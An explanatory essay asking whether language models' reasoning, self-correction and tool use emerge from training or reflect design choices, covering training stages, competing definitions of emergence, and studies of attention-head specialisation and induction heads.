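# Do reasoning, self-correction and tool use emerge from training? Learned and designed structure in language models

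## What is the claim, and how are these models made?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Since OpenAI released the first of its o1 models in September 2024, developers have built what they call reasoning models. Given a hard question, a reasoning model writes a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. It often reviews and changes these steps, and many such models can also use a calculator, a search engine or a code interpreter before answering.

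People often say that nobody programmed language models to reason in steps, correct themselves or use tools, and that these habits arose because training rewarded right answers and the habits make right answers more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, credits reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, and says of the model: "It learns to recognize and correct its mistakes." *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, makes the point more strongly. It says that the researchers did not teach their model R1-Zero how to solve problems, but that "we simply provide it with the right incentives", and the strategies followed. Neither passage is about tools, which the popular version of the claim adds.

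To judge the claim, we need to know what a model had already learned before it was trained with rewards, and who chose the material it learned from. Explaining this requires some technical terms.

### Tokens, parameters and loss

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token on the list comes next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, billions of numbers that start out close to random. Training consists of adjusting these numbers.

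The adjustment needs a measure of error, called the loss. For next-token prediction, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. Training software then calculates how the total loss J would change if each parameter θ changed slightly. It replaces θ with θ − ε·∂J/∂θ, a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, where ε sets the size of the step. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, compares this method, called gradient descent, to finding the bottom of a valley in the dark by letting a ball roll a little, stopping it, and letting it roll again.

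Nothing in this procedure is specific to grammar, arithmetic or French. Yet GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some ability to translate, although nobody had set translation as a task. Hanada explains that its web training text happened to contain sentences that gave a phrase in both English and French, and a model predicts such sentences better if it can translate. The loss therefore pushed the parameters towards translation. This kind of push, whether from a prediction loss or a reward, can be called optimisation pressure.

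### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer holds a list of numbers for each token in the text and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions. At the word "Franklin", for example, an attention head compares that position with the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and brings in a mixture of their information in proportion to the weights. The mixture can point to Rosalind Franklin if "DNA" appears earlier, or to Benjamin Franklin if "kite" does. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

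A layer runs several heads in parallel because a single set of comparisons could not easily track many kinds of relation at once. The designers fix the number of heads, but, as Hanada says, "we do not specify which head learns which kind of relation".

Researchers can study what a head does by ablating it. They switch it off, for instance by replacing its output with zeros, and run the model again on the same text. If the model can no longer copy a name from earlier in the passage, the head contributed to copying. If nothing changes, researchers can conclude less, because another component may do the same work.

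### Sampling an answer

The model outputs only probabilities for the next token. Ordinary software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks something other than the most likely token. Near zero, it almost always picks the most likely one, while higher settings give more varied text.

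A model can give many different answers to the same question, so a score means little unless we know how many samples were used. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a competition exam for strong American high-school students, with a single sample per problem. A majority vote over 64 samples raised the score to 83 per cent, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 samples raised it to 93 per cent. These gains came from the procedure that people had built around the model, while its parameters stayed the same.

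### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, and at each stage they make different choices.

| Stage | What pushes the parameters | What people choose |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Prediction loss on trillions of tokens of general text | The architecture, the sources, the filters, the proportions |
| Mid-training | The same loss on a smaller, selected body of text | How much maths, code and question answering to add, and whether to add worked reasoning |
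| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | The same loss on example answers | The questions, the answers and their format |
| Distillation | The same loss on answers that another model wrote | The teacher model, and which of its answers to keep |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | Reward for answers that the model itself samples | The questions, the reward, the prompt template, the length limit |

A base model is a model before any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but it may already have been trained on worked reasoning during mid-training, the stage after pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the data for every stage. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Mid-training added 100 billion, less than 2 per cent of that amount, and included reasoning traces, the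 written steps that precede an answer, to prepare the models for later stages. The base models were then trained on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens to help them handle long documents.

The developers then made several models from this base. They trained the thinking version with SFT on long reasoning traces, then preference tuning, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning. The version without visible thinking got fine-tuning data written specifically for function calling (tool use). For a research version called RL-Zero, they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without fine-tuning. Ettinger and colleagues say they wanted this version because the leading open experiments of this kind start from models whose pretraining and mid-training data are secret, so outsiders can't tell what reinforcement learning added to what the model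 had already learned from that data.

Developers pick a curriculum even within reinforcement learning. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) gives the settings for a rerun of the later training stages of the smaller OLMo 2 1B. Reinforcement learning ran twice, first on a mixture of school maths, harder maths and instruction-following tasks, then on the harder maths alone.

Distillation can produce long reasoning without any reward. Hanada describes s1, a model from a group at Stanford and the University of Washington. The group collected 1,000 questions with reasoning traces generated by a Google Gemini model, and fine-tuned an existing Alibaba model on them. Training took 26 minutes on sixteen processors, and the resulting model solved more problems the longer it reasoned. Someone who didn't know how s1 was trained could easily think it had developed its reasoning habits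 on its own.

In reinforcement learning nobody supplies the answer. The model samples answers to a question, something scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. With verifiable rewards the scorer is a simple program, which might check whether the final number matches the known solution. In the plainest version of the method, the parameters move along the average, over sampled answers y to a question x, of

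R(x, y) · ∂ log π(y|x) / ∂θ

where R is the reward and π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the answer y. Hanada points out that the second factor is the same gradient as in ordinary prediction training. The differences are that the model wrote y itself, and that the reward weights it.

An answer that the model never samples adds nothing to the average in the formula, so reinforcement learning can directly strengthen only what the model already produces at least occasionally. The reward applies to the whole answer, so in this plain version every token in a successful trace gets equal credit, including tokens that didn't help.

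### One problem, several answers

Five apples cost $15. A shopper buys six apples and two oranges, pays $50 and gets $20 back. How much is one orange? An apple costs $3, so six cost $18. The shopper spent $30, which leaves $12 for two oranges, or $6 each.

A base model, which has only been pretrained, has learned to continue text, and in much of its training text one exercise follows another. Hanada warns that such a model may respond to a question with a string of related questions and never answer it.

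In February 2025, Hanada gave ChatGPT the problem and told it to leave out the reasoning. ChatGPT, which had been trained for conversation with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, answered $5. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got the question without that instruction. It worked through the steps to $6, wrote "Wait, let me verify that again", repeated the calculation, then set the problem up as algebra and got $6 a third time.

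The comparison is unfair because Hanada had forbidden ChatGPT, but not R1, to show its steps. When he asked ChatGPT to explain its reasoning, it too wrote out the steps and got $6. ChatGPT could therefore already do the arithmetic, at least on this problem, but R1 wrote out and checked its steps without being asked. Asking for reasoning can have a large effect. Hanada reproduces an earlier experiment in which adding the line "Let's think about this logically" raised one model's accuracy on arithmetic word problems from 17.7 to 74.5 per cent, while adding "Abrakadabra!" instead gave 15.5 per cent.

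### What counts as reasoning, self-correction and tool use

The safest definitions rely on behavior an observer can see. By such a definition, a model reasons if it writes intermediate steps before its final answer and gets more answers right with the steps than without them. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh et al., 2026), a survey of more than 300 papers, finds that researchers mostly test reasoning this way, by checking whether a model can keep up a coherent chain of inference or revise a conclusion when new evidence comes in.

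A model corrects itself if it writes something wrong and then replaces it with something right, without anyone pointing out the error. Writing "wait" does not by itself count as self-correction. In the orange problem, R1 checked an answer that was already correct, so it corrected nothing. But when Hanada asked it for the solutions of x³ = 1, it made a mistake about which coefficient gives the sum of the roots and corrected it in the next sentence.

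In tool use, the model still only produces tokens, but some of them form a request in an agreed format, such as for a search or a calculation. Separate software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

Some researchers still object to the word "reasoning". In *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute grants that the method works, but says that the written steps need not match the model's internal process and that many of them can be removed. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University calls these written steps, or traces, "mumblings". His laboratory swapped correct traces for wrong or irrelevant ones and saw no drop in performance on a formal reasoning task. Another group found that between 30 and 60 per cent of the steps in open reasoning models had minimal causal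 effect on the answers to maths questions. Kambhampati suspects that the models perform something closer to retrieval, in which the trace fills the context with text that makes a correct continuation more likely. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) makes a more theoretical argument. It says that a transformer maps a bounded stretch of text to probabilities for the next token, so outputs that look like reasoning reflect statistical regularities and are not guaranteed to be logically consistent. That description seems right, but it would also fit a flawless logical calculator whose next output depended only on a bounded stretch of its earlier output, so it cannot by itself show that no reasoning happens.

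Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses much of the criticism, and told Quanta Magazine that one well-known set of negative results, from Apple, came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. The researchers Quanta interviewed agreed that failures in small open models may not carry over to the newest commercial ones. Others accept the term "reasoning", including Willison, who thinks, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, that it lacks a robust definition for language models but is adequate. The experiments with swapped and deleted steps are serious evidence against reading a trace as a report of how the model reached its answer. They don't address how models came to write traces, which can still be studied using the behavioural definition.

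### What people design

"Nobody designed it" could refer to a model's architecture, its objective and data, or its behaviour. People design the architecture, setting the number of layers and heads and the form of the computation in each. They also choose the objective and the data. The claim could be true only of the behaviour, where it means that nobody wrote a rule to make the model break problems up or recheck its work.

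The claim that reasoning emerges from training is largely right for R1-Zero, because DeepSeek left the content of the reasoning to training. However, DeepSeek's prompt template required the model to reason before answering, and part of the reward depended on putting that reasoning between the proper tags.

The line between learned and designed structure is hardest to draw in the training data. Nobody chose GPT-2's web pages because they contained French, so its ability to translate was a by-product. The Olmo 3 developers did choose reasoning traces for mid-training because of their content. Nobody programmed the behaviour in either case, but only GPT-2's translation looks like a surprise. Anand and colleagues conclude that reasoning in language models is "not a single emergent capability" but a family of scaffolded behaviours, shaped by factors including supervision and task structure. Their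 survey includes systems with external memory, retrieval and hand-built workflows, so their conclusion is more persuasive for those systems than for a model solving a sum on its own.

The argument is most persuasive for tools. Training cannot reinforce search queries until someone has connected a search engine, chosen a query format, and arranged for the results to come back as text.

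## What would make a behaviour emergent?

Someone who calls a model's reasoning emergent may mean that nobody programmed it in, that neither the training data nor an earlier version of the model already contained it, that it appeared abruptly, or that it depends on a new mechanism inside the network. People often use evidence for one of these claims to draw a conclusion about another, so it helps to test each one separately.

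*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) traces the word "emergent" to G. H. Lewes, who wrote about evolution in 1877. The modern idea owes most to the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued in a 1972 essay, "More Is Different", that we can't understand a large collection of particles by extrapolating from the properties of a few. New properties appear at each level of complexity and need their own research, as biology does even though living things consist of chemicals. Anderson's argument doesn't require the new properties to appear suddenly.

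Language-model researchers mostly use a narrower definition. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) started with a general definition rooted in Anderson's essay, that emergence happens when "quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior". They then called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extending the smaller models' performance curve would not have predicted it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this sense and the older one as related but distinct in its explainer *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*.

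### Nobody programmed it in

To apply this test, we check whether people wrote the behaviour into the code, the prompt template or the reward. R1-Zero's habit of reasoning before it answers partly fails because DeepSeek wrote it into the template, but the model's reasoning strategies pass because nobody specified them.

But almost everything a neural network learns, including grammar, also passes this test. Anna Rogers and Alexandra Luccioni's *Position* (2023) collects the definitions of "emergent" in use and finds that researchers often apply the word to any property that a model shows without explicit training for it. This could mean that the model never saw relevant data, or only that its developers didn't know the data was there. They remark that, on the second reading, training a language model is "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web". For example, ChatGPT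 can produce plausible, though often illegal, chess moves, and the web is full of chess games. If emergence depends on what the developers knew, a behaviour can stop being emergent when somebody reads the data, even though the model hasn't changed.

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) doubt that a model without hand-written rules is therefore unprogrammed. They suggest that the training text may itself work as a kind of programming language, and they would hardly call a behaviour emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it in this way. Testing for hand-written rules is therefore useful for separating learned from designed structure, but passing the test does little to show that a behaviour is emergent.

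### It was not already there

To judge whether a behaviour is emergent, we can search the training data for examples of it, or we can sample the model from before the training stage in question and check whether it sometimes behaved that way already.

Rogers and Luccioni argue that nobody has successfully made the first comparison for a large language model. Outsiders can't make it for ChatGPT because OpenAI has not disclosed the training data. With open models, they can search the data for exact matches, but there is no accepted way to measure how much evidence it contained for a particular output. Writing new test questions doesn't solve the problem, because they may closely resemble old ones. In three popular question-answering benchmarks, about 30 per cent of the test questions had near-duplicates in the training sets, which are far smaller than a language model's. OpenAI may also have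 trained later models on the trickiest test cases that researchers had submitted to GPT-3. *A sanity check on emergent properties*, the abstract of a talk by Rogers, concludes that researchers have not established any generalisation beyond the training data and lack the methodology to do so.

This is a strong objection to confident claims about commercial models, though it leaves open whether those models generalise. It has less force for small models whose makers generate all the training data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained transformers from scratch on additions of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit additions. Some of the models succeeded without having seen any 40-digit sums they could have memorised, so they did generalise beyond their training data, though only by five digits.

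Comparing a model with an earlier version is easier, because it requires only that earlier model and enough samples from it, and it is more relevant to claims about reinforcement learning. But it can show only that a particular training stage added something. Long reasoning in s1 was new relative to the model before fine-tuning, but the Gemini traces in its fine-tuning data already contained it.

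### It appeared abruptly

Wei and colleagues plotted performance against scale, usually measured by the computation used in training. For an emergent ability, performance stays near chance over a wide range of scales and then rises well above it. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA, a Google model, did so until it reached 68 billion.

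Wei and colleagues included step-by-step reasoning in their list of emergent abilities. Prompting LaMDA to write intermediate steps for maths word problems gave no advantage over asking for the answer directly until the model had 68 billion parameters. But when other researchers fine-tuned models to write out the intermediate results of eight-digit additions, this helped models with as few as 40 million parameters, about 1,700 times fewer. Wei and colleagues warn that the threshold for an ability is not fixed, and that better data may lower it.

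Such thresholds can mislead experts. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even at 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause and proposed a different design. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without that redesign.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offer a simpler explanation for many of these jumps. Suppose that an answer is five tokens long and that a test gives credit only if all five are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p⁵. Here are four models of increasing size:

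| Chance that a token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.70 | 1.5 | 17% |
| 0.90 | 0.5 | 59% |
| 0.98 | 0.1 | 90% |

The models improve steadily and get steadily fewer tokens wrong, but the score in the last column looks more like a jump. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. With only 20 questions, the weakest model would get none right more than half the time, and a researcher might conclude that it lacked the ability altogether.

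The same calculation works on published scores. Krakauer and colleagues cite a three-digit addition benchmark on which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1 per cent, one with 13 billion scored 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion scored 80 per cent. If each answer had three digits with independent errors, these scores would correspond to about 22, 43 and 93 per cent accuracy per digit. Model size roughly doubled in the first step and grew more than thirteenfold in the second, so little of the apparent jump in scores remains to be explained.

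Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct them, instead of by exact match, the jump in performance became a smooth improvement. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match.

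Multiple-choice tests can produce the same effect without long answers. If a model raises its probability for the correct one of two options from 0.49 to 0.51, its grade goes from 0 to 1, but its squared error falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA using squared error (the Brier score), its jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared. They also made abilities appear to emerge in image-processing networks by setting a strict enough pass mark.

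"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade. This argument would be weaker if those were just the most common metrics, so the paper's experiments rescoring the same model outputs with other metrics are stronger evidence.

 

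Schaeffer and colleagues say that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but that language models may still have genuine ones. Schaeffer went further in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), saying there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". Rescoring a test can't settle that claim, because it is about emergence in Anderson's sense.

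The horizontal axis can also be training time instead of model size. Researchers describe induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, as forming suddenly during training, and DeepSeek reports an "aha moment" in the training of R1-Zero. Here too, the scoring method can make gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose that a solution has twenty steps and that any wrong step ruins it. Raising the reliability of each step from 90 to 98 per cent raises the chance of a correct final answer from 12 to 67 per cent. A reward that depends only on the final answer would rise dramatically, although the model might not have learned any new kind of skill.

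Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They measured the loss on six emergent tasks and found that it improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they thought harsh scoring was only part of the explanation, partly because it didn't account for the sudden improvement in intermediate steps. Rogers and Luccioni report Jason Wei's later argument that the harsh metrics are often the ones people care about. They reply that the jump may then be a property of the metric, since very simple networks show it too. Both points seem right. A sum with one wrong digit is useless to an accountant, so the jump in usable answers matters, but it is poor evidence that something abrupt happened inside the model.

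### What random seeds add

Zhao and colleagues, in a paper revised in February 2026, give the most interesting reply, because they find jumps that remain when the metric changes. Most scaling curves show one training run per model size. Each run depends on a random seed, a number that determines the model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. Zhao and colleagues wanted to know how much the seed mattered.

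For the addition task, they trained models from 200 seeds at each size, varying either the number of layers or the number of heads per layer. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, one that handled the longer sums well and one that failed. A researcher who trained one model per size could therefore see a sudden breakthrough or a fairly smooth curve, depending on the seeds. On a counting task with 250 seeds, seed 93 gave the sharpest jump and seed 205 the straightest line, with the same data and settings.

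The most common result jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. Some runs began to succeed at three layers, or at two heads per layer, well below the size at which most runs did. One failed run by a small model is therefore weak evidence that models of that size can't learn the task.

To check whether harsh scoring had created the clusters, the researchers replaced exact match with the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, which changes continuously, and the clusters remained.

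They then turned to Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba. Training many models from scratch would have needed too much computing power, so they took the version with half a billion parameters, randomised its last attention layer and its output layer, and trained it further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 5 per cent exam questions, most models scored near zero because they didn't give a valid choice. With 10 per cent, one group stayed near zero and another reached at least 25 per cent, the score for guessing. Above 20 per cent, all 80 scored around chance or better. A model three times as large consistently reached that level with only 10 per cent. The smaller model's loss on the exam also split into groups, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001), whereas the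 general training loss formed one smooth peak.

This is good evidence that abrupt differences between models can be real. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because the Qwen groups differed mainly in whether they had relearned the answer format. Partly erasing a trained model also only approximates training it again from scratch. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

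### It rests on a new mechanism

To call a behaviour emergent, Krakauer and colleagues want evidence of coarse-graining, not just surprise or suddenness. Coarse-graining means replacing a very detailed description of a system with a much smaller one that still predicts what it does. For example, engineers can use water's pressure and total mass to predict how it flows, without tracking each molecule. The smaller description "screens off" the details, which means that once we have it, knowing the position of every molecule adds little to the prediction.

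Krakauer and colleagues use water as an example of knowledge-out emergence, in which complex behaviour arises from many simple parts that follow simple rules. Brains, economies and language models are what they call knowledge-in systems, which extract structure from a complex environment. Nobody tunes individual water molecules to make waves, but training does tune a language model's individual parameters to reproduce patterns in text, so an impressive output may just reflect what went into the model. They therefore think that behaviour alone can't establish emergence in a knowledge-in system, and that researchers have to examine its internal workings.

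They list five conditions, and say that the term typically applies when at least some of them hold:

- adding components produces a new organisation with a simpler description;
- the system changes rapidly, as in a phase transition, into a state that needs a new description;
- the system forms compressed internal representations and uses them;
- it finds a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities;
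- it can use what it learned on one task to solve different ones.

"At least some" leaves room for judgement. Berti and colleagues turn the idea into a more practical test. They look for a small circuit that tracks the ability, check whether intervening on it changes the behaviour, and ask whether it explains the behaviour without reference to the rest of the weights. Ablation can help with the second step. By their account, researchers have begun to supply such evidence for a handful of abilities but have not yet tested most of the 137 that Wei and colleagues catalogued.

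OthelloGPT shows how hard the test is to pass. Researchers trained this small transformer only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. This looks like a compact model of a game that nobody had described to the network. But another group argued that the representation amounted to a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues, who see only weak evidence that the network used the representation to choose legal moves, leave the case undecided.

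Rogers and Luccioni think the philosophical sense of the word does apply to language models, because nobody can currently explain what the models encode by pointing to their weights, but they add that the same holds for a simple network that classifies movie reviews as positive or negative. Krakauer and colleagues set a better standard because it requires a positive finding, a smaller description that predicts the behaviour, and not just a gap in our understanding of the parts.

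### Passing one test and failing another

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) takes the competing definitions that Rogers and Luccioni collected and treats each as one aspect of how nonlinear systems behave. Even if that is right, the aspects come apart in particular cases:

| Case | Not programmed in? | Not already there? | Abrupt? | New mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 relearns the multiple-choice format | Passes | Fails: the training mixture contained it | Passes, when we compare individual runs | Zhao and colleagues did not test this |
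| Small transformers add 40-digit numbers | Passes, with help from position hints that people put in the data | Passes: training stopped at 35 digits | Passes, when we compare individual runs | Zhao and colleagues did not test this |
| OthelloGPT represents the board | Passes | Passes: the data contained only moves | No jump with scale claimed | Disputed |
| A programmer adds the last missing loop to a program, and it starts to work | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails: the programmer wrote the mechanism |

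The last case comes from Krakauer and colleagues, who use it to show that a sudden gain in performance need not involve emergence. Their own criterion, however, would count an ordinary calculator as emergent, because a short description of its arithmetic predicts its answers without mentioning electrons. They accept that all engineered systems screen off microscopic detail in this way, and say that we seldom call such systems emergent because people designed them to do what they do. So to apply the mechanism test, we also have to know whether the system learned the mechanism in training or somebody built it in.

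## Are attention heads specialised by design or by training?

Engineers designed attention heads but did not assign them different jobs, so heads specialise through training. People sometimes miss this when they contrast a model's reasoning, which emerged, with its attention heads, as if engineers had designed each head for a particular job. Attention heads are useful for distinguishing learned mechanisms from designed ones because anyone can read their design in a published formula and compare it with what trained heads do.

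### What the formula fixes

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer as a translation system. An encoder reads the source sentence and a decoder writes the translation. In the basic model, each token has a list of 512 numbers, and each attention step has eight heads:

MultiHead(Q, K, V) = Concat(head₁, …, head₈) · WO

headᵢ = Attention(Q·WQᵢ, K·WKᵢ, V·WVᵢ)

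Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d) · V

Q, K and V are tables with one row per token. In self-attention, all three are the same table. Each W is a matrix of parameters, and d, the width of each head, is 64.

A head multiplies each token's 512 numbers by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value, each a list of 64 numbers. To update a token, the head compares that token's query with every key, multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results to get a score. It divides each score by √64, which is 8, and the softmax function turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 16, 8 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, and then weights of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Without the division, the first token would get 99.97 per cent of the weight, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such extreme weights leave almost no gradient to learn from. The head then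 multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results.

Each of the eight heads produces 64 numbers per token. The model joins these into a single list, again 512 numbers long, and multiplies it by a final matrix, WO. The matrices in one attention step contain about a million parameters, all of which start out random.

| Part | What the designers fix | What they leave to training |
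|---|---|---|
| Size | Eight heads, each 64 numbers wide | How many heads end up doing useful work |
| Comparison | Query times key, divided by 8, then softmax | Which tokens match which (WQ and WK) |
| Reach | In the decoder, no position can attend to a later one | Which of the permitted positions get the weight |
| Output | A weighted sum of values | What information the head copies (WV) |
| Joining | Side by side, then one matrix | What each head contributes to the result (WO) |

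The attention heads in a layer all use the same formula, which doesn't assign grammar to one head and copying to another. Initially they differ only in their random weights, but that is enough for training to give them different roles.

Vaswani and colleagues chose the number of heads partly by trial. Keeping the amount of computation constant, they trained English-to-German models with different numbers of heads and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. Scores rose from 24.9 with one head to 25.5 with four and 25.8 with eight or sixteen, then fell to 25.4 with thirty-two. When they inspected the result, they wrote that individual heads "clearly learn to perform different tasks".

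### Grammar without grammar lessons

Researchers studied this more systematically in BERT, a Google language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Its basic version has 12 layers of 12 heads. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran it on newspaper sentences that linguists had annotated. For each word, they noted which other word a head gave the most weight to, and checked whether the annotation linked those two words. They compared the best head for each relation with a rule that always picks the word at some fixed distance:

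| Relation | Best head | Best fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|
| A direct object and its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| A determiner, such as "the", and its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| A possessive and its noun | 80.5% | 47.7% |
| A noun that modifies another noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Some heads had specialised in particular grammatical relations, but no head was good at grammar in general, and for some relations the best head hardly beat the rule. BERT was not trained on the annotations, and its head for possessives even differed from them, picking out the 's where the linguists had marked the owner.

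The most useful comparison for separating design from training is between BERT and a partly randomised version of it. Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically, using the attention weights of all 144 heads and standard word vectors. It was right for 77 per cent of words. When they kept BERT's word and position information but randomised its other parameters, the score fell to 30 per cent, close to the 26 per cent for always choosing the next word. The architecture was the same both times, so the difference came from training. Attention doesn't account for all of the 77 per cent, however, since a classifier that used only word vectors and the distances between words scored 58 per cent.

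Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, found that some heads in BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, tracked single grammatical relations, but none parsed whole sentences much better than a trivial baseline. Fine-tuning BERT on a grammar task or a meaning task did not substantially change the relations the researchers could extract.

Heads also seem to have learned a way to do nothing. Softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head can't attend to no token. In BERT's sixth to tenth layers, more than half of all attention went to a separator token, which people had added to mark the end of a passage. The head for direct objects mostly attended to the separator when the current word wasn't a noun. Changing the attention to the separator barely affected the model's output, which supports the suggestion by Clark and colleagues that heads attend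 to it when their usual function doesn't apply.

### How many heads does a model need?

A head may give most of its attention weight to a verb's object without the model using that information. Two research groups removed some heads from translation models to find out which ones matter.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) first sorted the most influential encoder heads by what they attended to. Positional heads put their largest weight on a neighbouring word at least 90 per cent of the time. Syntactic heads picked out a grammatical relation at least 10 per cent more accurately than a rule based on position alone. In each model, one head in the first layer favoured the rarest words in the sentence.

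They then multiplied every head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty for each gate that stayed open. In an English-to-Russian model, this removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads and lowered the score by only 0.15 BLEU. A model for film subtitles stayed within 0.25 BLEU of its original score with four encoder heads. The specialised heads were the last to be removed. When few heads remained, some took on additional functions, and positional heads began to track grammar as well. A head's function is therefore not permanently fixed by its position in the network.

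*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) tested the effect of removing heads from trained models without further training. In a large English-to-French model, switching off the 96 encoder heads one at a time changed the BLEU score significantly in only eight cases, and four of those were improvements. But when many heads were removed together, performance dropped sharply once about 20 per cent were gone from the translation model, or 40 per cent from BERT. Keeping only one head in the decoder's last layer of attention to the source sentence lowered the score by more than 13 BLEU points.

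Voita and colleagues removed almost 80 per cent of the encoder heads with little harm, which seems inconsistent with the result from Michel and colleagues. The difference is probably because Voita's model kept training during the removal, so the remaining heads could take over the lost work. Voita and colleagues therefore measured how few encoder heads a model needs after it has adjusted, while Michel and colleagues measured how many a finished model relies on.

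Spare heads seem to help a model learn good roles during training, even if it can later do without them. The pruning results therefore don't mean that the designers should have supplied fewer heads. Voita and colleagues also trained models from scratch with the same small numbers of heads that had survived pruning. In the most extreme case, the model trained from scratch scored 28.41, compared with 28.90 for the pruned model and 29.6 for the full one.

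Michel and colleagues also removed heads at different points in the training of a smaller German-to-English model. In the first two epochs (passes through the training data), the score fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, so most heads mattered about equally. From the tenth epoch onwards, they could remove up to 40 per cent of the heads and keep 85 to 90 per cent of the score. Some heads had come to matter more than others during training, although the model's design had not changed.

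### Induction heads, step by step

The best-understood specialised heads continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Take the words "Mrs Dursley smiled. Mrs" and treat each word as one token. A model with induction heads predicts "Dursley" in this way:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at "Dursley" attends one place back and copies information about "Mrs". The numbers at that position now encode both the word itself and the word before it.
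2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the query at the second "Mrs" with the earlier keys. The best match is the position that has "Mrs" recorded as its previous word, which is the position of "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies "Dursley" from there and raises its probability as the next word.

The method works for any pair of tokens, even pairs that never occurred in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore tested for induction heads with repeated sequences of random tokens, which a model could not continue by remembering common phrases. The method also needs two layers in an ordinary transformer, because the second head uses the first head's output.

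Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text better. They measured this ability by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a text with the loss on the 50th. Early in training, the later token's loss was less than 0.15 lower. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the gap grew to about 0.4 and stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump.

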